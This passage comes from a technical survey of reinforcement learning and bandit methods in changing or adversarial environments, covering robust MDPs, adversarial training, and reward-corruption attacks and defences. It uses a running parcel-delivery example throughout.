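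A method that keeps a library of old solutions improved average performance and reduced forgetting in simulated navigation and walking tasks. It assumes that each task lasts long enough for the agent to learn it, and the library helps less if nothing in it resembles the new conditions.

### Forecasting and planning with an outdated model

Forecasting suits an environment that follows a trend. Keplinger and colleagues mention an approach from 2020 in which the agent maximises a forecast of its future performance without modelling how the environment changes. Suppose one policy has scored 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78 over the last four months, and another has scored 0.80 every month. The first policy has the higher average, 0.84, but if the trend continues it will score 0.74 next month, so the steady policy is the better choice.

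The trend may not continue. A straight line fitted to the number of late parcels in the first month of snow would keep predicting increases after the snow had stopped. A sudden change, such as a landslip, may also come with no earlier trend to fit.

Sometimes an agent knows that its environment has changed but has no time to train a new policy. It can still plan. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, simulates many possible sequences of actions and picks the most promising next move. If the simulator is out of date, the plans may be wrong. The NS-Gym toolkit includes three planners designed for this situation:

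- PA-MCTS takes a weighted average of the returns found by search and the values from a policy trained before the change. The old policy may be slightly wrong, but it can steady a search that has little time.
- ADA-MCTS learns the new dynamics as it acts, and acts cautiously where it is uncertain.
- RATS assumes that the environment will change in the most harmful way that a limit on its rate of change allows.

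### Training one policy on many simulations

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for change before deployment. Developers vary the simulator's settings, such as friction or the weight of a load, and train a single policy for the highest average return:

max_π E[V(π, θ)], with θ drawn from the chosen range of settings

A policy trained in this way doesn't have to detect a change, but without memory it can't adapt to one. If the simulator draws Route A's reliability uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.75, and the best fixed choice is to take Route A every morning. When snow lowers Route A's reliability to 0.6, the agent keeps taking it, although Route B would deliver more parcels on time.

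With memory, the policy can learn to try Route A for a few mornings and switch if the results are poor. Like in-context methods, it recognises conditions from experience. But if Route A's reliability never changes within a training episode, training provides no incentive to check the route again later.

The choice of training settings also affects how well policies generalise. Keplinger and colleagues trained separate policies for nine settings of a physical parameter and measured how well they generalised to the full range. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart of varying mass, policies trained at evenly spaced settings scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, and those trained at randomly chosen settings scored 0.67. Random settings did better when the task was to drive a car out of a valley under varying gravity, scoring 0.34 against 0.19.

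### Results from NS-Gym

Keplinger and colleagues used their toolkit to compare six algorithms. Besides MCTS and the three planners above, they tested AlphaZero, which guides its search with a neural network trained before the change, and DDQN, which learns the values of actions and doesn't search.

All the agents trained in fixed environments, and then the environment changed after their first move. In Frozen Lake and Bridge, where agents cross slippery grids, the probability of moving in the intended direction changed from 0.7 to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. In Cliff Walking it fell from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. In CartPole, the pole on the cart became 10 or 15 times as heavy.

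The agents either received notice of the change or did not. With notice, the planners could use an up-to-date model, while DDQN had 0.4 seconds to collect data and update its network. The table gives average scores for the largest change in each environment, first without notice and then with it. The highest possible score is 1 in Frozen Lake and Bridge. Cliff Walking gives 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 100 for each fall. CartPole gives 1 point for each step that the pole stays up.

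| Algorithm | Frozen Lake | Bridge | Cliff Walking | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 0.11 / 0.09 | −0.58 / −0.28 | −1,594 / −1,768 | 641 / 679 |
| AlphaZero | 0.06 / 0.10 | −0.26 / −0.18 | −544 / −588 | 273 / 902 |
| DDQN | 0.22 / 0.20 | −0.82 / −0.82 | −1,743 / −913 | 139 / 231 |
| PA-MCTS, one quarter old policy | 0.15 / 0.13 | −0.58 / −0.52 | −1,572 / −1,668 | 467 / 703 |
| ADA-MCTS | 0.67 / not tested | −0.54 / not tested | −1,503 / not tested | not tested |
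| RATS | 0.60 / 0.61 | −0.98 / 0.34 | −778 / −1,078 | not tested |

No algorithm was best in every test. The two cautious planners, ADA-MCTS and RATS, did far better than the others on the slipperiest Frozen Lake, but RATS without notice had the worst score on Bridge. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notice generally helps. The table supports this only weakly, because notice raised 11 of the 19 scores that can be compared and lowered 7, and many differences are within the margin of error.

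Notifying the agent of changes mattered more in some tests with continuous change. When the pole in CartPole grew heavier at every step, notification raised PA-MCTS's score from 109 to 1,392 and MCTS's from 149 to 703, while AlphaZero's fell from 251 to 204.

A small change may need no response. When Frozen Lake became slightly less slippery than in training, DDQN scored 0.91 without notice of the change but 0.53 with notice, so a hurried update can be worse than no update.

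These tests mostly measure planning within a single episode. They give little information about how an agent would learn over weeks.

### What kinds of change an agent can follow

All these methods work only if past experience is at least partly relevant to present conditions. With a sliding window, the change must be slow enough for the agent to collect useful data before they go out of date. With restarts, the environment must stay the same long enough for the agent to relearn and then benefit from what it learned. Memory helps when old conditions return or new ones resemble those in training, and forecasts help when the change follows a rule. Domain randomisation works only if the developers foresaw the range of conditions and one policy can do well across it.

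As Gafni and colleagues note, no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret without some such structure. Gerogiannis and colleagues consider drift that never dies down. If the environment changes by c in every round, the total variation is about cT, and the T^(2/3) bound becomes c^(1/3) T. The agent never catches up, but the loss may be tolerable. Ignoring constants, the loss per round is about 0.01 if c is one millionth and 0.1 if c is one thousandth.

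A rival might set up new roadblocks sooner because the agent has adapted to the last ones, whereas the timing of snowfall doesn't depend on the agent. Suppose each of two roads delivers on time with probability 0.8 when clear and 0.5 when blocked, and the rival blocks whichever road the van used the day before. The delivery agent has a change detector and switches roads after ten mornings of poor results. It then gets one clear morning on the new road, followed by ten blocked ones, so its average is (0.8 + 10 × 0.5)/11, or about 0.53. If it switched after only five bad mornings, the average would still be 0.55. An agent that chose its road by coin toss every morning would average 0.65.

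The number of changes now depends on the agent, and faster detection produces more of them. A change occurs every 11 mornings, so L is about T/11 and √(LT) is about 0.3T. A loss of 0.3 per morning is the whole difference between a clear road and a blocked one, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Wei and Luo's analysis excludes this dependence on the agent by having the environment fix all its reward functions before the first round. In DARLING's analysis, the adversary is oblivious and chooses only the starting states.

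An agent can sometimes learn from an opponent that reacts to it. This rival follows a simple rule, which an agent could discover if it considered yesterday's choice. The agent could then alternate between the roads and never meet a roadblock, at least until the rival noticed and changed the rule.

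## Whether planning for the worst case serves both goals

Against the rival who blocked whichever road the van had used the day before, an agent that tossed a coin every morning did better than one with a change detector. The coin-tossing agent learned nothing, and it didn't need to know whether it was facing a rival or bad weather. Perhaps, then, a single goal would be enough. The argument for this is short:

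1. A changing world and an attacker both present the agent with some environment from a set of possible ones.
2. A policy that earns at least v in the worst environment in the set earns at least v in all the others.
3. So a policy chosen for the worst case is robust to both change and attack.

A return guaranteed in the worst environment is also guaranteed in all the others. It is less clear that weather and a rival can both be treated as a choice of one environment from a set, because weather keeps changing and a rival reacts to the agent. Even if the argument holds, the guaranteed return, v, may be too low to be useful.

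### The robust Markov decision process

A robust MDP replaces the single dynamics P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, the collection of possible environments over which a worst-case method guarantees its result. The agent looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V(π, P)

V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. Theorists often describe the minimum of V over P as the choice of an imaginary opponent called nature.

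Planners often build the set by estimating each transition probability from past data and including every P within some distance of the estimates. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), if such a set contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, the chosen policy earns at least its guaranteed return with probability at least 95%. This protects the agent against estimation errors from having too little data, provided the dynamics don't change after the data are collected.

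To find the policy, one solves the robust Bellman equation, where v(s) is the guaranteed return from state s and γ is the discount factor:

v(s) = max_{π(· | s)} min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

A computer can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge.

The result is the true guarantee only if the set is rectangular, meaning nature can pick the worst case for each part of the environment independently. In an s-rectangular set, nature picks the transition probabilities for each state independently of the other states. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, it also picks them independently for each action. Rectangularity makes nature's problem easy to solve because, for a fixed policy, picking the worst probabilities in each state is just like picking an action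 in each state of an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of a single policy can be NP-hard.

The two kinds of rectangularity can give different guarantees. Suppose a van can cross a river by either of two bridges, and exactly one of them is open. An (s, a)-rectangular set treats the bridges separately, so it has to include the case where both are closed, and no policy can guarantee any chance of crossing. An s-rectangular set can keep the constraint that exactly one bridge is open. The van can then cross with a probability of one half by choosing a bridge with a coin toss.

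Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain the difference between (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets by when nature chooses. Nature chooses after seeing the agent's action if the set is (s, a)-rectangular, and before seeing it if the set is s-rectangular.

### When a changing worst case is no worse than a fixed one

In the max-min objective, nature picks one member of the set before the agent starts and keeps it. Snow and rivals don't behave like that. Grand-Clément compares this fixed worst case with ones in which nature may pick a new member at every step. The bridges, a simplified version of one of his examples, show how much the difference can matter:

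| When nature decides which bridge is open | Crossings the van can guarantee in 200 days, on average |
|---|---|
| Once, before the first day | 199.5 |
| Every day, before the van chooses | 100 |
| Every day, after the van chooses | 0 |

If nature decides once, the van can choose a bridge by coin toss on the first day, and that day's trip shows which bridge to use for the other 199. If nature decides anew every day, earlier trips don't help with the next choice, so there is, as Grand-Clément says, "no value in learning", and the van can do no better than toss a coin every day.

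The fixed and the changing worst case have the same value under certain conditions:

- If the set is (s, a)-rectangular, they are equal even when nature sees the agent's action before it chooses.
- If the set is s-rectangular and convex, they are equal when nature sees the state but not the action. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.

The bridge set is not convex, because it contains only "first bridge open" and "second bridge open". Adding their mixtures would add an environment that picks the open bridge at random every day. That environment's rule never changes, but the van has nothing to learn from it, so the guarantee against a fixed worst case would also fall to 100.

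If the set is not rectangular and nature sees the state, a changing worst case is as bad as a fixed one from the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. Even when nature has to choose before seeing the state, a changing worst case can be worse than a fixed one. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One member of the set always sends the agent to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the set includes their mixtures. By alternating between these two members, nature moves the agent at every step, so the agent earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the worst fixed mixture still leaves it with a return of about 5 out of a possible 10.

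For rectangular, convex sets, the single-goal argument therefore withstands a serious objection. A guarantee derived for an unknown but fixed world also holds when the weather changes every day and when a rival reacts to the van's location. If the set is (s, a)-rectangular, the guarantee also holds when the rival reacts to the van's choice of road.

In these results, though, a "fixed" worst case is the same whenever the agent returns to a given state but can differ from one state to the next. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. A rectangular set allows the mass and length to change at every step, regardless of their previous values. Its "fixed" worst case might be a pendulum that is heavy when it hangs down and light when it stands upright. A policy that prepares for this pendulum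 will be more cautious than any real pendulum requires.

### Two hundred days on two routes

The delivery agent's two routes show what the guarantee is worth. If the agent takes Route A (0.6 to 0.9) with probability x and otherwise Route B (0.7), its worst-case chance of being on time is:

0.6x + 0.7(1 − x) = 0.7 − 0.1x

This is highest when x = 0, so the worst-case plan is to take Route B every day.

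Suppose that over 200 days, snow keeps Route A's chance of an on-time delivery at 0.6 for 100 days, and the chance is 0.9 for the other 100. In a second case, there is no snow, but a rival lowers the chance to 0.6 whenever the van takes Route A. The table gives the average number of on-time deliveries under three plans.

| Plan | Snow on half the days | Rival slows Route A whenever the van takes it |
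|---|---|---|
| Route B every day (worst-case plan) | 140 | 140 |
| Route A every day | 150 | 120 |
| Route A when it looks clear, otherwise Route B | 160 | 120 |

The switching plan assumes the agent gets immediate notice of the snow. Such notice doesn't help against the rival, who acts only after the van has set out. Route A looks clear every morning, so the agent takes it every day.

The guarantee holds, since the worst-case plan earns 140 in both cases. Against the rival, that is 20 more than either of the other plans earns. In the snow, it is 20 less than the switching plan earns and 10 less than taking Route A every day earns. An agent that follows the worst-case plan is robust to snow in the sense that snow never makes its results worse, but it doesn't adapt to snow, and its dynamic regret is 20.

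Whether the guarantee is worth the earnings it gives up depends on how likely the rival is. If the manager assigns probability q to the rival and 1 − q to the snow, the switching plan earns 160 − 40q on average, which is more than 140 when q is below one half. The max-min objective does not include q, so Route B maximizes it even when a rival is very unlikely.

The manager could give up less by planning for a smaller set of possibilities. If the notice is reliable, Route A's reliability is known to be 0.9 on clear mornings and 0.6 on snowy ones. The worst-case plan for that set is to switch, which earns 160. But the set leaves out the rival, and the plan earns 120 when the rival attacks. A set large enough to include the attack would make the plan ignore the forecast and do worse in snow.

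A trial period wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent tries Route A for 20 mornings and, if the results are good, uses it for the remaining 180. A patient rival can leave the road alone during the trial and slow it afterwards. The agent then earns 18 + 108 = 126, which is 14 less than it would have earned by taking Route B every morning.

### Limiting how fast the worst case can change

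Zouitine and colleagues propose time-constrained robust MDPs to reduce this excess caution. A list of parameters ψ, such as the pendulum's mass and rod length, determines all the transition probabilities together. From one step to the next, ψ can move only a limited distance:

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L

What nature can do next now depends on the present value of ψ, so ψ becomes part of the state. Nature's move is a small step b of length L or less:

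v(s, ψ) = max_π min_{‖b‖ ≤ L} E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′, ψ + b)]

The next state s′ follows the dynamics for ψ + b. If the agent can see ψ, repeated updating converges to the guaranteed return, as in the ordinary robust MDP. If the agent can't see ψ, there may be no best policy that depends only on the state.

Suppose the delivery agent can see that Route A's reliability is 0.9 today and knows that it can change by at most 0.01 a day. Even in the worst case, Route A stays at least as good as Route B for 20 days and brings 15.9 on-time deliveries in that time, compared with 14 for Route B. This raises the guarantee for 200 days from 140 to 141.9. The gain is small, but the plan also lets the agent keep using Route A for as long as it remains the better road.

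Zouitine and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. Each robot had three uncertain parameters, scaled to run from 0 to 1. L was 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. To score each method under slow change, they trained a separate adversary against each finished policy and let it move the parameters within that limit. To score it under fixed conditions, they tried 1,000 combinations of parameters and recorded the worst and average results.

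In the table, a score of 0 matches TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a score of 1 matches M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters with no limit on how fast they change. The time-constrained agent in the table did not observe ψ.

| Training method | Worst slow change | Worst fixed conditions | Average fixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
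| RARL, which also trains against an adversary | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 with the time constraint | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

Preparing for sudden jumps in the parameters made M2TD3 perform much worse when they changed slowly or not at all. Domain randomisation, which trains for the average rather than the worst case, beat it in two of the three tests. Adding the time constraint recovered the lost performance and did no detectable harm in the worst fixed conditions, although the margins of error there are too wide to rank the methods with confidence. The gains varied between robots. Against slow change, the time-constrained agent scored 5.16 on a one-legged hopping robot but only 1.38 on a two-legged walker.

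A limit on the speed of change is realistic for a rod that stretches with wear or for traffic in a busy town (another example from Zouitine and colleagues), but not for the rival, who can lower Route A from 0.9 to 0.6 within a minute of the van turning onto it. A planner who assumes a limit of 0.01 a day has no guarantee against such a sudden drop. As with the smaller set for snow, the assumption that makes the policy less cautious about natural change also removes the protection against an attacker.

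### Adversaries as a training method for natural change

Worst-case training can be useful even without a guarantee. Several research groups that expected no real attacker have trained agents against an artificial adversary, hoping the agents would then cope with ordinary changes.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, a method meant to help robots trained in simulation cope with differences in mass, friction and other conditions. Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ, so they treated all such differences as extra forces. For example, higher friction has much the same effect as a force at the robot's feet that opposes its motion. A second policy learns to make the robot fail by pushing it at chosen points, such as the feet or torso. The two policies take turns learning, as in ATLA.

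Pinto and colleagues trained robots with standard mass and friction and then varied both. The ordinary policies did much worse when friction changed. The RARL policies held up better, and they also did better over a range of torso masses. Even in unchanged conditions, the best RARL policy scored 7% higher than the best ordinary one on a simulated running robot and 8% higher on a walking one, though it scored about 1% lower on two other robots.

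Pinto and colleagues warn that large adversarial forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. Developers therefore limit the adversary's force so that the robot can learn. This is a sensible compromise for natural change, but a real attacker isn't bound by that limit.

Later researchers found that one adversary is often not enough. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. Varying the wind at random around zero doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out. The robot needs to train for a strong, steady wind that could come from either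 side.

The method trains several adversaries at once and picks one at random for each episode. That adversary adds its own commands to the agent's, at up to a quarter of the agent's maximum strength. If the agent becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can exploit this by pushing the other way.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested agents against adversaries from other training runs to check whether they had learned more than the behavior of their own adversaries. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while training against three produced agents that did well against nearly all the adversaries. The researchers also tested the agents with new combinations of friction in different parts of the simulation. The table gives the average rewards.

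| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training with several adversaries clearly did better than training with one on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, but the number made almost no difference on Ant. In separate tests that varied the whole robot's mass and friction, training with one adversary did slightly worse than training with none on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, which conflicts with Pinto and colleagues' findings. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues' adversary worked better because its designers had carefully chosen which joints it could push.

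On Hopper, adding adversaries improved results up to three, after which results began to decline, possibly because each adversary gets less training when more of them share the same number of episodes.

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, say they are concerned with natural changes, not a malicious actor. They trained each agent against two simple adversaries that slightly altered the state the agent reached after each action. On three of five robots, the agents coped with a wider range of masses and frictions, with little loss of performance in normal conditions. The results on the other two, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, were disappointing.

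Stanton and colleagues also compared an adversary that used the gradient of the agent's own value estimates to find the most harmful change, as a white-box attack does, with one that applied a simple learned formula. The gradient-based adversary was less reliable for training. They suspect that the gradient leads to states where the agent's estimates are wrong rather than states that are actually bad for it. If so, full access to the network may not make an adversary more useful for training.

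### Changes outside the set

Stanton and colleagues note that the worst-case guarantee covers only the changes their adversary can produce, and only if training finds the true optimum. Many natural changes fall outside that range. An extra kilogram on a robot's torso adds about 10 newtons of weight, so an adversary limited to 5 newtons can't imitate it. Vinitsky and colleagues think all their mass and friction tests were probably beyond what their adversaries could represent. Their agents improved on most of those tests anyway, which is encouraging, but the theory doesn't explain the improvement or predict when it will happen again.

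A worst-case policy can do especially badly outside the set of environments it was planned for, because it favours the option the planner was surest about. The delivery agent takes Route B every day because the set fixes that road's reliability at 0.7. If unexpected roadworks lower it to 0.3 for 100 of the 200 days, the agent makes 100 on-time deliveries on average. Route A would have averaged at least 120 in any environment in the set.

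Making the set larger can also leave the planner with no basis for choosing between the roads. If the set allows both roads to fall to 0.3, every policy has the same guarantee of 60 deliveries, so the max-min objective ranks them equally. No set of this kind can represent a new road that opens after the planner has finished, because all its members share the same states and actions.

Leaving snow or roadworks out of the set of conditions a planner prepares for doesn't make them more likely, but an attacker who learns what was left out can deliberately cause it. For example, a rival that learns the van takes Route B every morning has reason to block that route rather than Route A.

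## When real change and tampering produce the same data

An agent that learns while in use has to decide how far to trust its data. When new data starts to disagree with old data, the agent should adapt quickly if the world has changed, but wait longer if someone may be falsifying the data. Sometimes real change and tampering produce the same data, so the agent can't tell from the data alone which response is right.

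Suppose the delivery agent never sees its parcels arrive and relies on a report from the customer's phone after each trip. For months, the reports put Route A's reliability at 0.9 and Route B's at 0.7. Then, for 100 days, Route A's reports fall to 0.6 while Route B's stay the same. Snow may have slowed Route A, or a rival may have broken into the reporting system and be changing a third of Route A's on-time reports to late ones, while the route itself is as reliable as before. The table shows how many on-time deliveries the agent loses compared with taking the better route.

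| | Snow has slowed Route A | The rival is falsifying reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays on Route A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent moves to Route B | 0 | 20 |

The reports follow the same probabilities in both cases, whichever road the van takes, so a rule that uses only the reports will behave the same way in both. If the rule sends the van down Route A on a fraction x of the days, it loses 10x deliveries in the snow and 20(1 − x) under the attack. No value of x makes both losses zero. The worst-case loss is smallest at x = 2/3, where the rule loses about 6.7 deliveries in either case.

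*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) uses an argument of this kind for bandits. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but in each round an attacker swaps the two rewards with probability one half. Both arms then appear to give 1 half the time. The learner can't identify the better arm, so its loss grows in proportion to the number of swaps, even if it is told how much tampering to expect.

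### What breaks the tie

The argument assumes that the agent has no information except the reports, that the attacker can imitate a real change exactly, and that only true deliveries count. The best action must also differ between the two cases. If Route B's reliability were 0.5, for example, the agent should stay on Route A whether or not the reports were true.

A second source of information can distinguish real change from tampering if the attacker can't tamper with it too. Suppose the manager phones the customers after 20 trips on Route A and treats the fall as real if 15 or fewer parcels arrived on time. This test gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time, whether the fall is real or faked. If the fall is real, the agent loses about two deliveries by making those 20 trips.

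A limit on tampering can also be enough for the agent to choose a route. If 60 of 100 reports from Route A are on time and the rival can falsify at most five, no more than 65 parcels really arrived on time. Route B would have averaged 70, so the agent should switch to it. If the rival can falsify 30 reports, as many as 90 parcels may have arrived on time, and the agent can't tell which route is better.

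Knowing how the world changes also helps. If road conditions never shift by more than 0.01 a day, a reported overnight fall of 0.3 must be false, although a rival who knows this can lower the reports gradually. The manager may also know the probability of tampering, q. Staying on Route A then loses 10(1 − q) deliveries on average and moving loses 20q, so the agent should move only if q is below one third.

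Sometimes the agent knows exactly how the data have been distorted. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) studies changing rewards that reach the agent through a known distortion, such as random errors added to protect users' privacy. Suppose each phone reverses its report with probability 0.2. A true reliability of x then appears as 0.2 + 0.6x, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 appears as one from 0.74 to 0.56. An agent that knows this formula can reverse it to recover the true values, apart from chance error, but an attacker wouldn't normally reveal how they distorted the data.

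### Corruption budgets and variation budgets

Corruption is falsification of the data an agent learns from while the true environment stays as it was. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a way to limit it. If r_k(t) is the original reward of arm k in round t and r̃_k(t) is the altered one, the total corruption is:

C = Σ max_k |r̃_k(t) − r_k(t)|, summed over t = 1, …, T

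A corruption budget caps this sum, while the variation budget V limits changes in mean reward from one round to the next. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) describes corruption as alterations around a fixed problem and nonstationarity as persistent changes in the means.

The table applies both measures to Route A's reports. The middle column shows the results if each pattern reflects real change, and the last column shows the results if the reports were falsified and the road's reliability is still 0.9.

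| Reported reliability of Route A | Variation, if real | Expected corruption, if false |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.6 for one day, then recovers | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Falls to 0.6 for 100 days, then recovers | 0.6 | 30 |
| Falls to 0.6 and stays there for the last 200 days | 0.3 | 60 |
| Alternates daily between 0.6 and 0.9 for 100 days | 30 | 15 |

A lasting fall in reward uses little of a variation budget V but a lot of a corruption budget C, because an attacker has to keep falsifying reports to produce it. Chen and colleagues note that dynamic regret can be sublinear only if V grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Guarantees that add C to the regret likewise need C to grow more slowly than T. A single lasting fall meets the condition on V, but if the learner's model treats it as corruption, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes useless.

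### Which rewards count

In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the attacker changes the arms' mean rewards from round to round. A non-stationary bandit could produce the same data. The two settings differ in scoring, because regret under attack is still calculated from the original means.

Lykouris and colleagues count regret on the altered rewards. In their example of a restaurant recommendation service, they class both competitors' fake reviews and construction next door as corruption. Counting the altered rewards makes sense for construction, because diners have a worse evening, but less sense for fake reviews, which don't change the food. Gupta and colleagues argue that with fake reviews or fraudulent ad clicks, the aim is to do well on the genuine rewards.

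The regret a learner can achieve depends on whether it is measured on the altered or the true rewards. EXP3 keeps its static regret near √T on the altered rewards however much tampering there is, but no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C on the true rewards. Gupta and colleagues explain how both can hold when the attacker swaps the two arms' rewards. EXP3 does much worse than the benchmark in the rounds without tampering and better by a similar amount in the swapped rounds, so its total regret on the altered rewards stays small.

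Hu and Chen (2025) state in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* that the two ways of counting regret differ by at most a multiple of C. This difference matters little when C is small, but in the delivery example C is about 30 and only 20 deliveries are at stake.

### How cheaply an attacker can steer a learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker positioned between the environment and the learner. In a large recommendation system, for example, the attacker might break into the software that matches each click to the article shown. The attacker sees every choice and reward but doesn't know the arms' true mean rewards. Its goal is to make the learner keep choosing one inferior arm, called the target.

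The attacker acts only when the learner picks an arm other than the target, lowering the reward just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. The learner soon stops choosing the other arms, so the attacker rarely has to act again, and the total change it makes to the rewards over T rounds grows only like log T. Raising the target's rewards would work too, but the attacker would have to change them in almost every round.

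Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two standard algorithms, each choosing between two arms. The first, ε-greedy, usually picks the arm with the best average reward but occasionally picks at random. Under attack, it chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. The second, UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. Under attack, it chose the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack.

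Their analysis puts no limit on how far the attacker can lower a single reward, whereas a delivery report can only change from on time to late. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) uses this kind of model, reduces the total manipulation needed to steer UCB to about √(log T), and proves that no attack can do much better. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) steers UCB by changing its choice of arm before it reaches the environment, with total manipulation that grows logarithmically.

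These attacks need few false reports, partly because a good learner quickly abandons arms that look bad. Suppose the delivery agent judges Route A by its last 16 trips, of which 14 were on time. If a rival changes three of the on-time reports to late, the average falls to 11/16, or 0.69, and the agent moves to Route B. If the agent tries Route A again every 20 mornings, the rival needs at most five more false reports to keep it away for 100 days. With eight false reports, the rival makes about 19 more deliveries late.

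A longer memory makes the attack harder. With a window of 72 trips, 65 of them on time, the rival would have to falsify 15 reports to make the agent leave. But the longer window also delays the agent's response to a real landslip.

### Learning despite false rewards

Algorithms that permanently discard arms are especially easy to fool. Active arm elimination tries the arms in turn and drops any whose results fall clearly behind. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker who falsifies roughly the first log T rounds can make the algorithm drop the best arm for good.

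Their remedy is to run several versions of the elimination method in parallel. The slower versions take part in fewer rounds, which the learner picks at random, so they receive only a small share of the false rewards. The random selection protects them because the attacker has to alter each round's rewards before it sees the learner's choice. The slower versions can also eliminate arms from the faster ones.

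Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR, never discards an arm. It divides time into epochs, which normally get longer, and in each one it still plays the worse-looking arms a few times. How many times it plays each arm depends only on the previous epoch's results, which limits how long a false reward can do damage. With K arms and total corruption C, its regret is about KC plus the usual regret for uncorrupted rewards. When the arms' average rewards are hard to tell apart, it can tolerate corruption of about √(T/K) over T rounds with little extra regret. For ten arms and a million rounds, that is roughly 300, ignoring constants and logarithms.

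The factor K comes from a weakness an attacker can exploit. By falsifying the best arm's rewards for a whole epoch, the attacker makes all the arms look equally good, and BARBAR then spends a much longer epoch comparing them again. Hu and Chen removed this weakness by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving the spare rounds to the arm that looks best. Their regret is about:

C + Σ (log T)² / Δ_k, summed over the inferior arms

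Δ_k is the best arm's mean reward minus that of arm k. The formula leaves out constants and a term that doesn't depend on T. Since regret proportional to the corruption C is unavoidable, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C by more than a constant factor.

*Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* reports that other researchers have extended corruption budgets to episodic reinforcement learning, where the attacker may alter rewards or transitions. Altered transitions are hard to classify as true or false data. If an attacker moves a robot to another state, as in one of the attacks that McMahan and colleagues describe, data showing the robot in that state is accurate even though the attacker caused the move.

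Some algorithms need to know the corruption budget beforehand. Liu and Lai's defence takes an upper limit A on the total amount of manipulation and keeps regret to about the larger of log T and A. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that one earlier method guarantees sublinear regret only while the true corruption stays below the assumed level. Beyond that level, its regret bound grows in proportion to T.

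### Changing rewards and false reports together

The algorithms above assume that the true rewards don't change. Di and Gu (2026) allow both real change and falsification in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In their setting, the weights may change in every round, and the attacker falsifies the reward after seeing the learner's action.

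Di and Gu give two reasons why the falsification can't be treated as just another change in the weights. The falsification can depend on the learner's latest action, and regret is calculated from the true rewards.

Seeing the action also lets the attacker exploit the extra weight that EXP3 and similar algorithms give to rewards from rarely chosen actions. If the learner takes an action 1% of the time, each reward from it counts 100 times as much in the estimate. The attacker can wait for those rounds and falsify only them. Di and Gu's algorithm limits how far any one reward can move the estimates. For K actions, its regret on the true rewards is about:

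√(dT log K) + dC

This guarantee's dependence on both T and C is nearly the best possible, but the learner has to know C. It also doesn't resolve the delivery agent's dilemma. With two routes, d is 2, so if C is 30 the second term is about 60, three times the number of deliveries at stake. The guarantee is also for static regret, which can be low even if the learner hasn't followed the changes.

### Drift detectors and planted data

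Programs that classify a continuous stream of data, such as payments or sensor readings, face a similar problem. Researchers call a change in the data "concept drift". A typical drift detector warns when the classifier's errors rise, and the system starts saving recent examples to train a replacement. If the change continues, the replacement takes over.

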